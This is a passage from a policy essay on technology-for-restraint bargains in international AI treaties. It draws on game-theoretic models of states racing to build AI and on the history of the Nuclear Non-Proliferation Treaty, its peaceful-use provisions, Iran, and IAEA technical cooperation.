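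Research on nuclear bargaining provides a fairer test of the argument for cash. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models attempts to buy out another state's weapons programme through bargaining with no fixed end date. In the model, a rising state may choose not to build weapons when it faces a credible threat of preventive war. The abstract of a Stanford FSI talk, *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), adds that concessions can credibly persuade a state not to build weapons, but that a state may build them anyway if it expects to lose the ability to do so later. This is close to the case in which Velden races at a gap of four. Payments can keep working as long as the recipient remains able to build what the agreement forbids, but they tend to fail if that ability is fading.

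Another way to use money is to make winning less valuable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers windfall clauses, under which the winner of the race shares part of its prize with the others. At the right percentage, the race is no longer winner-takes-all and the incentive to deploy first shrinks. But the winner would have to pay after it had won, when the others would be least able to force it to. A technology-sharing bargain has an advantage here because both sides exchange things of value before anyone has won.

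How Ostra shares its technology also matters. Ostra might let Velden use a tool on Ostra's computers without ever learning how it works, an option Stafford and Trager mention in passing. The arrangement may then come to resemble a cash payment, because the gap in knowledge would keep growing.

### Cheating that the other side cannot see

The basic model assumes that each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this in two separate extensions.

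In the first, Velden can do research in secret. It cannot make much use of its discoveries without exposing the research, but it can build on them and perhaps reach transformative AI first. If the research goes badly, it still has the tools that Ostra sends. The main risk is an accident, which would reveal the programme and end the deal. For some parameter values Velden would cheat, and Ostra, expecting this, never agrees to share. For others the deal survives without inspections. Cheating is not worthwhile if transformative AI is probably many periods away, or if accidents are likely or very harmful. Velden also has to pay for its own research while Ostra is sending it discoveries for free, and in some cases that cost alone is enough to deter it from cheating.

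In the second extension, Velden cannot see whether Ostra has made a discovery, so it cannot demand one in return. Instead, Ostra hands over one discovery every K periods. Because discoveries arrive at random, the technology gap between the two states varies unpredictably. After a run of bad luck, Ostra may have nothing Velden lacks and miss a delivery. Velden cannot tell whether Ostra had nothing to share or was withholding a discovery, so the deal collapses. Even so, numerical results suggest that such a deal can be worth signing if the probability and the benefit of each discovery are both in a middle range and few discoveries are likely to be transformative.

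In each extension, one side lacks information and the other has full information, so neither extension shows that a deal could survive if both sides lacked information. The deals hold only for some parameter values, and nobody knows which values describe AI. Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need some way to detect cheating on a large scale.

Better information might not always help. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that when states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically to win if they are close. Public information still lowers risk in their model, except when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In that situation, an inspection showing Ostra that Velden was only weeks behind could do harm.

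### When the leader has to stop as well

Stafford and Trager's model fits a two-tier treaty much better than a tool-only treaty. In the model, the laggard gives up transformative AI and the leader goes on to build it, which is the leader's main reward for sharing technology. A tool-only treaty removes this reward because it bars the leader from building the system too. Stafford and Trager leave possible limits on the leader outside the scope of their draft, but they note that for the most dangerous technologies, a total ban on some research may be better for humanity as a whole.

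A tool-only treaty also changes the assumption about cheating. Velden's greatest worry would be that Ostra is secretly getting closer to transformative AI, whereas in the original bargain Velden has little reason to worry about this because it has already conceded that race. Inspectors would have to watch both states, and Ostra might find it easier to cheat than Velden would, because it has more chips and researchers.

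The model's treatment of knowledge is also a problem, because it puts all discoveries on a single ladder, with transformative AI on a rung somewhere above. Sharing keeps the distance between the two states constant, but it moves the laggard up. If the gap is two, then after ten exchanges Velden is eight discoveries beyond where Ostra began. Ostra can accept this as long as it is climbing too. But under a treaty meant to keep every state below a certain rung, each exchange would bring Velden closer to that rung. So the bargain would have to rely on tools that are not on the ladder, and the model cannot show whether such tools exist.

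Part of the argument for sharing technology rather than paying cash also weakens. In the model, payments unravelled because the leader kept advancing and left the laggard hopelessly behind. If both states stop work on general AI, the gap in that technology stays roughly the same, so Velden can still race and Ostra still has a reason to pay. Cash may therefore work better under a tool-only treaty than in the model.

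Three more general conclusions still hold. A supplier can respond to a breach only if it delivers in instalments rather than handing over everything at the start. A rival close behind has the strongest temptation to cheat, whether or not the leader is also bound. The supplier also needs its own reason to keep delivering, which under a tool-only treaty would have to be fear of what Velden might build. The specific range of gaps does not carry over, because its upper limit depended on what Ostra stood to win.

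The lagging state might even have to offer concessions to the leader. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a treaty between unequal states and finds that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still want to join, given plausible views about the prize and the danger. A sufficiently confident leader would refuse, but the laggard could then offer it concessions. Under a tool-only treaty, Ostra might give up more than Velden does and ask for concessions in return.

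In some models both sides stop, but these models leave out technology sharing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms that can each race, slow down or pause, and they suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

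The outcome depends on how dangerous an all-out race would be. In one of the paper's examples, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown if the danger is below 0.5 on the example's scale. Above 1, endless racing is no longer stable, because a firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not. Between 0.5 and 1, either a joint slowdown or endless racing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. At 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it races too. This small difference is enough to keep the leader racing unless it expects its rival to slow down as well.

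In this model's slowdown, the leader holds back until the follower catches up, and then they advance together at the pace of safety research. A treaty built this way would address Velden's complaint that a freeze preserves today's ranking. Velden could develop up to the common limit and might then need fewer tools as compensation, but Ostra would have to accept the loss of its lead.

Secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain. If firms keep new models secret for a while before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, a joint slowdown holds only if this delay is short enough.

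### How sharing changes the time left to respond

A treaty can bind both states only if each can detect cheating early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this condition for a pause in frontier AI between a leader and a follower six months behind. The calibration is illustrative, but it can help show how shared tools would affect a tool-only agreement.

Each state gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A state that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheating state is back to 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, since a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 are together worth 2.5. That threshold is well below the 69% in Velden's case because a state caught cheating here loses the whole benefit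 of the pause, not just a set of tools.

Monitoring costs money, however, and neither state will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. Monitoring has to be more intensive when there is less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.89 months. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would take 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme launched after 24 months would take only 5.74 months to catch up. The agreement stops being worth its cost after month 18.9, although neither state has broken it and the visible gap has not changed.

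Gan does not consider shared tools, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Suppose Ostra provides tools worth 0.1 to Velden while giving up almost nothing itself, and if Velden cheats, it keeps them until it is caught. The agreement then lasts until about month 20, a gain of less than two months. If the tools also helped a secret programme catch up one month sooner, the agreement would end around month 16, earlier than without the tools. On these figures, even a small contribution to Velden's forbidden research would outweigh the benefit meant to keep it compliant.

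Ostra would have to watch for the spread of ideas, which is less obvious than a stolen model. In Gan's calibration, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. The follower has less to copy as it closes the gap, so a leader that halts with a six-month lead stays ahead for 12 months. Halving the rate at which ideas spread would add 2.9 months to the catch-up time. A sharing programme that puts Velden's engineers in regular contact with Ostra's could easily raise that rate and shorten the catch-up time. The problem is worse when the follower has as many chips as the leader. Starting six months behind, such a follower would catch up in 4.4 months if it relied on its own research, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

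Safety research looks better to share. Gan examines an agreement in which the follower does as much safety research as the leader for as long as both comply. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, and in the model it does not help a secret programme. In the first test, it raises B and leaves p unchanged. The agreement would last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. In practice, safety research may be harder to separate from other research, since a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too.

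Shared tools also make the threat to punish cheating more believable. Stafford and Trager's bargain relies on a threat to race for ever, which is a strange threat from states that signed a treaty because racing might kill everyone. Gan shows that if a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in the scenario behind the calibration, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart its programme, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. Cutting off Velden's tools is a much milder penalty, but Ostra could carry it out without endangering itself.

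Shared knowledge can also cause accidents. Stafford and Trager's bargain assumes it won't, because the leader has already tested what it shares. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), their second preliminary draft, written with Dafoe, models states that can deploy a technology at once or wait until they understand the risks better. It finds that helping a laggard catch up raises the danger to everyone if the laggard is weak or only moderately hostile, because such a state will not use the risky technology while it is behind. Helping a capable and very hostile laggard catch up lowers the danger, because that state is already cutting corners in the hope of winning. By this account, the states that Ostra could most easily help are often those whose catching up would raise the danger.

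Even sharing safety knowledge can fail to reduce the total risk, because states may respond to a safer technology by deploying more powerful versions of it. This can cancel the improvement or even raise the total risk. Stafford and colleagues find that further improvements do reduce the total risk once the technology is safe enough, and that this point comes sooner between bitter rivals because they were already taking large risks.

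## How the nuclear treaty traded peaceful technology for restraint

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, so it provides a longer test of trading technology for restraint than any model can. There is fairly good evidence that the offer of peaceful technology persuaded states to sign, but much less that it stopped any state from building a bomb.

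### Atoms for Peace

The United States first tried secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred American officials from sharing nuclear technology even with close allies, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers donate uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency, which would distribute it for use in farming, medicine and electricity generation. The donated material would no longer be available for weapons.

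The IAEA was founded in 1957, but the nuclear powers donated little to it, and it never became the bank Eisenhower had described. Suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly. After Congress relaxed the law in 1954, the United States signed dozens of cooperation agreements.

Safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check for diversion to weapons, at first covered only what a supplier had provided. A state could run an American reactor under inspection and build an uninspected one next to it. India objected even to these limited safeguards. Its delegate Homi Bhabha argued in 1956 that inspecting only the recipients would divide the world into haves and have-nots.

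A country that received Atoms for Peace help therefore promised only not to misuse that help. In AI terms, Velden would agree not to misuse Ostra's drug-design tool but could still build general AI by itself. The NPT required a much broader promise that also covered a country's other nuclear work.

### How peaceful uses entered the treaty

Ireland first proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. Experts at the time worried less about civilian reactors than about American plans to station nuclear weapons with Germany and other NATO allies, according to *Nuclear Policy 101* (2021), a set of teaching materials. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) likewise traces the treaty to a deal between the superpowers over nuclear sharing in NATO. The drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in 1965 gave other states no right to peaceful technology.

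By 1967 the superpowers were close to agreeing on a joint text, and states without nuclear weapons began to object. They would have to renounce these weapons and admit inspectors to their civilian plants, while five countries would have to do neither. West Germany feared that inspectors would learn industrial secrets and that its companies would lose business to American ones. India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, said that states without nuclear weapons could tolerate apartheid in nuclear arms but not in their economic development.

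The superpowers responded by improving the offer in stages. Their identical drafts of August 1967 recognised a right to develop nuclear energy and to take part in exchanges of information about it. Mexico then proposed that states able to help should have a duty to do so. The next draft, in January 1968, included a version of that duty and directed help especially to members without nuclear weapons. In May, after more complaints at the General Assembly, the superpowers added equipment and materials to the exchange, required all members to facilitate it, and mentioned the needs of developing areas. President Johnson had also offered in December 1967 to accept IAEA safeguards on American civilian facilities, which answered part of the West German complaint.

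Several countries also wanted explicit rights to fuel-making technology and an obligation on suppliers to provide nuclear fuel (Goodman, 2026, *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*). The superpowers, which jointly decided how to respond to amendments, accepted neither request. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. India abstained and has never joined.

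### What Articles III and IV require

Under Article III, each member without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Members may not supply nuclear material, or special equipment for processing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. Inspectors must avoid hampering members' economic development.

The first paragraph of Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they comply with the articles that forbid the spread of weapons. The second requires all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and requires those that are able to contribute to peaceful applications in other countries to do so.

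These duties are firmer than the good-faith collaboration in Miotti's compute treaty, but they still give a state seeking technology little to enforce. Article IV names no technology, quantity, price or supplier. Goodman notes that this vagueness was deliberate. The United States made clear during the talks that the exchange would not override its export controls or intellectual property rules, and that no supplier would have to provide anything in particular. A member could therefore receive nothing it asked for and struggle to show that anyone had broken the treaty.

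The most troublesome gap concerns uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons designers want about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. Because the early stages of enrichment take the most work, a state that has made reactor fuel has done more than half the work of reaching weapons grade, and a state that has reached 60% has done nearly all of it.

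The treaty does not mention enrichment. Goodman reads it as generally allowing members to enrich uranium under safeguards and not for weapons. The Johnson administration told the US Senate the same in 1968. A state loses this protection if it works in secret or diverts material, but it can still come very close to a bomb without clearly breaking the rules. An AI treaty that protected "peaceful AI research" in equally general terms would have a similar weakness. Velden could gather the chips and engineers for a forbidden training run and remain in compliance until the run began.

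### Whether it was a bargain at all

Historians disagree about whether the United States ever agreed to reward states for giving up nuclear weapons. Dane Swango (2014), in *The United States and the Role of Nuclear Co-operation*, argues that it did not. The United States was already spreading civilian nuclear technology before the treaty, and it went on helping states that stayed outside the treaty. American companies built the reactors at Tarapur in India, which started up in 1969, and sold Brazil its first power reactor soon afterwards, although neither country had joined.

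The terms could even favour states that had not signed the treaty. A member had to open its whole civilian programme to inspection, while a non-member could at first buy a reactor and open only that reactor to inspection.

The United States also had its own reasons to want the treaty. Miller (2015) argues from archival documents that American officials were fairly relaxed about selected allies getting the bomb in the 1950s, and came to support a universal ban once they feared that each new nuclear state would prompt its neighbours to follow. *The Nuclear Club*, a history, recounts that in May 1968 Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, asked graduating officers how long it would be until "Germany, Japan, Italy, India, and others" had built a bomb. A government with that fear would want other states to sign whether or not it thought it owed them anything in return.

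But Swango's argument is mostly about what Washington thought it owed, and it leaves open what other governments needed before they would sign. The repeated changes to the text in 1967 and 1968 suggest that the peaceful-use provisions mattered to those governments. The dissertation *Into the bargain* also argues against explaining the treaty by American and Soviet dominance alone. Most plausibly, the superpowers wanted the treaty for their own security, found they could not get it with prohibitions alone, and added a promise that required little of them because they had already decided to sell reactors.

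Members still disagree about what the treaty promised in return for restraint. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, calls peaceful cooperation an integral part of the "grand bargain" in its *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) uses the same phrase for an exchange of restraint for progress on disarmament, and does not mention reactors. Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*, counts both peaceful cooperation and disarmament as rewards. A state that signed mainly for disarmament will not see peaceful technology, such as a radiotherapy machine, as a sufficient return, even if it is delivered promptly.

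### Whether the offer brought states in

The best case for the offer comes from Rebecca Davis Gibbons's *Supply to Deny*, which looks at how governments decided whether to join the treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on recipients joining non-proliferation agreements. According to the Belfer Center's summary, the case studies show that nuclear supply then became an effective way to persuade states to join. The treaty had promised technology from the start, but that promise became a much better reason to join once suppliers withheld technology from states outside.

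Egypt shows how strong this incentive could be. It signed the treaty in 1968 but would not ratify it while Israel stayed out. By the late 1970s, Egypt wanted nuclear power stations, and potential suppliers wanted Egypt to join the treaty. It ratified in February 1981, with Israel still outside, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States a few months later. By ratifying, Egypt gave up its most useful diplomatic leverage against Israel, apparently to get reactors.

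Egypt then waited four decades for the reactors. Construction of its first nuclear power station, supplied by Russia, began only in 2022. Money troubles and the Chernobyl accident caused much of the delay, so it can't be blamed entirely on the suppliers. Still, Egypt stayed in the treaty throughout, without the benefit that had helped persuade it to join. Its 1979 peace treaty with Israel and the large American aid that followed may explain its restraint better than the reactors do, and may also have made ratification easier.

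Ukraine received more, and sooner. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, though Moscow kept the launch codes. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, beginning with 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and the United States would help pay. The fuel was valuable to Ukraine, which was short of energy and in debt to Russia. The deal also included American money to dismantle the weapons and, by the end of the year, promises from the United States, Britain and Russia to respect Ukraine's borders. Ukraine joined the NPT in December 1994 as a state without nuclear weapons.

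It is hard to say how much the fuel contributed to that decision, because Ukraine's leaders had asked for security above all and could not easily have taken control of the warheads or afforded to maintain them. Russia delivered the fuel, but it broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A supplier can deliver uranium in instalments that the recipient can count, whereas a promise not to invade has to hold indefinitely. This is an argument for offering tools rather than guarantees in AI treaties, though tools may not protect the state that accepts them.

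### Whether members held back because of the treaty

Members of the NPT have pursued nuclear weapons much less often than non-members, but this alone is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them, because the states that never wanted weapons had the least reason to stay out. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons and all of them join. The other 20 stay outside, and 10 of them start weapons programmes. No member has a programme and half the non-members do, even though the treaty has not changed any state's behaviour.

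Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) tried to correct for this by using states' records on other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make commitments of this kind. This allowed a fairer comparison between members and non-members, and membership was still associated with a lower chance of pursuing nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrained any state. Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) also credits the treaty with an effect and emphasizes members' confidence that other states are complying.

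Even a careful comparison cannot fully account for a government's private intentions. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991. A data set would record it as a member without a weapons programme, although it decided to disarm before joining. If membership does restrain states, the cause may not be peaceful technology, because membership also brings inspections, a legal ban and the fear of sanctions. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result does not separate these effects.

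Some of the restraint might have happened anyway. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that in 1963 the US Defense Department predicted eight more nuclear powers, for a total of twelve. Today there are nine. The department thought states might hold back because of cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions, moral pressure and the hope that the weapons would not spread. It made this assessment five years before the treaty, so it could not have considered Article IV, but most of its reasons have nothing to do with receiving technology.

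Security guarantees are probably the most important rival explanation for nuclear restraint. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build weapons and nuclear-armed neighbours to fear, but both could rely on American protection. They also bought and built many reactors, so it is hard to tell from their cases whether protection or access to peaceful technology mattered more.

South Korea's case better separates the effect of the reactor sale from that of the alliance. Canada insisted that South Korea ratify the NPT before buying a Canadian reactor, and it did so in April 1975. Yet it kept trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, which it could have used for weapons. It dropped the purchase in early 1976, after the United States warned that their whole relationship was at risk. It seems that the reactor sale secured ratification, but that the alliance did more to stop the weapons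 work. This fits the broader argument in Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that the United States can use its leverage to persuade governments to give up fuel-making when they believe their ties with Washington depend on it.

If so, the nuclear precedent is weakest for rivals, the case that matters most to an AI treaty. Ostra could threaten to abandon an ally that cheated, but Velden is a rival with no alliance to lose. Even allies may not be able to count on security guarantees. The Belfer Center (2025) lists uncertainty about American security commitments among the problems facing Washington as the NPT comes under strain.

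### The bargain in 2026

The peaceful side of the treaty has done quite well, judging by what has reached members. Six countries used nuclear power in 1968 and more than 30 do now. The IAEA's yearly spending on technical help rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. Goodman calculates that it grew about 50% more than inflation, population growth and the agency's larger membership can explain. Donors also gave extra money to projects in NPT members as a visible reward for joining. The sums remain modest, however, since $156 million split among well over 100 countries is roughly $1 million each.

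The Non-Aligned Movement complains mostly about what suppliers withhold. In its May 2026 statement, it objected to export controls drawn up by groups that exclude many developing countries, and it claimed a sovereign right to "the full national fuel cycle", which includes enrichment. An earlier paper by the movement argued that a state under full safeguards has already given the necessary assurance, so suppliers should not restrict what it can buy. Suppliers reply that controls make cooperation possible by reassuring them that nobody will misuse the exports. Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, finds little evidence that the controls have infringed members' rights.

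The complaint about help for outsiders is more awkward for the suppliers. The movement wants a complete ban on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty that do not accept safeguards on their facilities. India has been able to buy reactors and fuel since 2008, although it has nuclear weapons and never signed the treaty. If a state can get the technology without joining, members are giving up nuclear weapons in return for something that others receive without doing so.

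The movement was also wary of offers to guarantee supplies of nuclear fuel. When President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 to give countries that renounced enrichment reliable access to fuel, some governments suspected an attempt to take away their rights. Ostra should expect a similar reception if it first promises to share AI with Velden for peaceful purposes and later offers finished tools in exchange for Velden giving up the ability to make them.

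The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, but not because of these disputes. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that regional disputes had also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail.

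Disarmament fared worse than peaceful uses. The five recognised nuclear powers worked together to strip the draft of specific commitments to reduce their arsenals, three months after New START expired without a replacement. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate, when they were meant to depend on one another. A state that wanted to keep its AI lead under a two-tier treaty could face the same charge after a few decades, even if it had delivered every tool it promised.

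### Iran's claim to peaceful use

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and claims the benefits of Article IV more insistently than almost any other member. In March 2026, it submitted a paper to the review conference arguing that the right to peaceful nuclear energy covers enrichment and must be free of conditions. According to Pandey, the paper cited earlier conference documents in support. In May, Iran's Foreign Ministry (2026) went further, stating that any measure meant to hamper the right, even partly, "materially breaches the Treaty". On that view, worries about proliferation could never justify restricting a member.

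Article IV does not support such a broad claim, since the right exists only in conformity with the treaty's bans. In 2005 the IAEA's board found that the hidden programme, which came to light in 2002, had put Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The United States concluded that the secret work was for weapons, though Iran has always denied seeking them. If the American conclusion is right, Article IV did not protect that work.

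Iran has a stronger case when it argues that the NPT sets no limit on how far a member may enrich uranium. *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports Iran's position in December that no binding instrument establishes a 3% ceiling. The 2015 nuclear deal set a limit of 3.67%, but that deal was separate from the NPT. So are the UN Security Council resolutions demanding a halt to enrichment, which Britain, France and Germany say came back into force in September 2025, a claim that Iran, Russia and China dispute.

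After the United States left the 2015 deal, Iran enriched some uranium to 60%, far above what a power station needs. According to Pandey, it did so both to protest and to gain bargaining power. By mid-2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, which by the IAEA's rule of thumb would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The treaty was therefore left to restrain only the last and shortest stage of enrichment.

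Technology-sharing does not explain all of this. Iran got its first centrifuge designs and parts from the black-market network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, while open cooperation, mainly with Russia, gave it the power reactor at Bushehr. Article IV gave Iran a respectable argument for keeping technology it had acquired outside that cooperation. An AI treaty could create the same problem, even if its members shared no dangerous tools, by recognising a right to peaceful AI and letting each state decide what counts as peaceful.

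Because of the safeguards, other governments knew the size of Iran's stockpile to within a fraction of a kilogram until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

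The attacks, and the war that began in February 2026, have weakened Iran's reasons to stay in the treaty. In March a member of parliament introduced a bill to leave it, and a spokesman for the parliament's national security commission said that membership "has had no benefit for us" (Flatoff 2026, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*). Iran did get a reactor and years of technical help, but a government under bombardment is unlikely to give these much weight. Other states may conclude that membership offers little protection once powerful rivals distrust them. The attackers could answer that Iran caused this distrust by hiding its work and enriching uranium to such high levels.

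Iran has not left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In November it said it had not suspended its commitments, according to *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026). But days later, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (Euronews, 2026) reported that legislators were again discussing withdrawal. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr and that Iran had not accounted for its highly enriched uranium. Under Article X, a member that wants to leave must give three months' notice and explain why. By staying in the treaty and refusing access, Iran avoids giving that warning and keeps its claim to the rights of a member.

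## Whether nuclear assistance helped states pursue weapons

Offering a government peaceful nuclear technology can persuade it to sign a treaty, but the technology can also help it build a bomb. Critics of Atoms for Peace were making this argument by the 1960s, and since about 2009 political scientists have tested it by comparing the help states received with the weapons programmes they started. Their results conflict, mostly over civilian reactors and uranium work. Little evidence suggests that help with medicine or farming brought any state closer to a bomb.

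### India's test and the limit that followed

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not provide for inspections. Over the next two decades, American institutions also trained more than a thousand Indian nuclear scientists and engineers. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and, in May 1974, exploded a nuclear device made from it. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans 2011) quotes the arms control analyst Joseph Cirincione as saying, "We basically gave it to them." The Indian government called the explosion peaceful and maintained that it had kept its promise.

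India clearly used foreign help to make its nuclear device, but it might have succeeded without that help. It had a large scientific establishment and could probably have built a suitable reactor by itself eventually. Henry Sokolski, another critic whom Hymans discusses, thinks nuclear weapons would have spread even without Atoms for Peace, though much later and to fewer states.

The test made suppliers more careful with technology that produces bomb material directly. In 1977 the IAEA decided to stop helping with enrichment and reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel). It continued to help with uranium mining, fuel making and reactors.

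Some American officials doubted that such a narrow limit was enough. They told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, that knowing how to design an ordinary power reactor may help a state build one to make plutonium (*Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 2009). Experience in handling radioactive materials could also help with a weapon. The IAEA did not class either kind of expertise as sensitive.

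### Who asks for help and who approves it

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme gives member states equipment, training and expert help at their request. For the 2028–2029 programme, governments had until 31 May 2026 to submit notes on what they wanted, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines for the Planning and Design*. The IAEA advises them to use their previous allocation as a guide to how much they can expect.

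IAEA staff screen these ideas, and governments then develop them into full proposals. In the cycle that GAO described, the IAEA's Secretariat decided by July which proposals to back. A committee of the 35-member Board of Governors considered them in November, and the Board gave final approval for a project's whole life, usually three or four years. A project might pay for laboratory equipment, visits by foreign experts, courses or fellowships to study abroad. About 1,600 people a year received these fellowships in the late 2000s.

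The IAEA's technical cooperation programme had 890 active projects and spent $114 million in 2010, and it has grown since. In 2024 it supported 151 countries and territories. More than half of the money went to health, nutrition, food and agriculture, including cancer treatment and pest control, according to the agency's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). Energy received 5.3%, or about €7.3 million. The programme's growth may not last, since the G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, noted with concern that its total new resources fell in 2025.

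Most of the money comes from a fund to which each member is asked to contribute a set share. The United States pays about a quarter but cannot choose which projects its contribution supports. A state can receive help without paying. Iran contributed nothing in 2024 and received €460,805 for its national projects, mostly for training and experts rather than equipment.

### What the reviewers could see

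The programme's managers do not distinguish between trusted and distrusted governments. Its head told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries", and its rules forbid political conditions that go beyond the IAEA's statute. States outside the NPT can take part, including Pakistan, which received about $17 million between 1997 and 2007. So can states that refuse the additional protocol, which gives inspectors the wider access they need to look for hidden nuclear work. Such states received 46% of the programme's spending in 2007.

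Even evidence of cheating did not automatically stop the help. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in 2005, but the agency did not restrict Iranian projects until February 2007, after the UN Security Council had acted. In November 2008, while inspectors were investigating whether Syria had secretly built a reactor, the board approved a study of whether Syria could build a nuclear power station. American officials had called the project "wholly inappropriate" at that stage, but the IAEA's director general thought it would be wrong to block the study before his inspectors had checked the allegations. Both positions are reasonable. Because suspicion usually comes long before proof, an AI treaty that promised members technology would need a rule for cases like this.

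The United States began reviewing proposals more systematically after GAO recommended it in 1997. From 1998 to 2006, the Department of Energy and its national laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals, but for 1,519 of them (97%) they had only the project's title. The IAEA keeps each proposal confidential while developing it with the applicant, so other governments learn the details late, if at all.

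In 2006 Iran asked the IAEA for help with its heavy water reactor at Arak, under the title "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". The reactor could have produced plutonium for weapons, although Iran said it was for medical isotopes. The IAEA's Secretariat approved the request, and the board turned it down only because the United States and other governments objected.

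The American reviewers identified 43 of the 1,565 proposals as possible proliferation risks or as needing more information. The IAEA approved at least 34 of these. The State Department was supposed to follow up the reviewers' concerns, but it could document what it had done in only one case, the Arak reactor. The 43 proposals are under 3% of the total, which fits GAO's earlier finding that the vast majority of projects involved no sensitive transfers. But the count could be too low, since reviewers who had only a proposal's title could easily have missed a dangerous project, or too high, since some of the 43 may have been harmless.

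Since 2004 the IAEA's Safeguards Department has also reviewed proposals and the equipment that projects buy. Its staff know far more than an outsider who has only a list of titles, so these reviews may work well. However, the IAEA would not even tell GAO how many proposals had raised concerns. The State Department said no project in Iran, Syria, Cuba or Sudan had been shown to contribute to a weapons programme. GAO replied that the department knew too little about the projects to be confident of this.

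Many recipients oppose stricter screening. In June 2026 the G-77 and China called the existing guidelines "sufficient and effective" and said nuclear security should not be a condition of assistance. They regard technology transfer as the IAEA's main job, so they see further conditions as reducing what they were promised. At the same meeting, the EU (2026) also supported a "demand-driven and non-discriminatory" programme.

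### Fuel-cycle projects and weapons programmes

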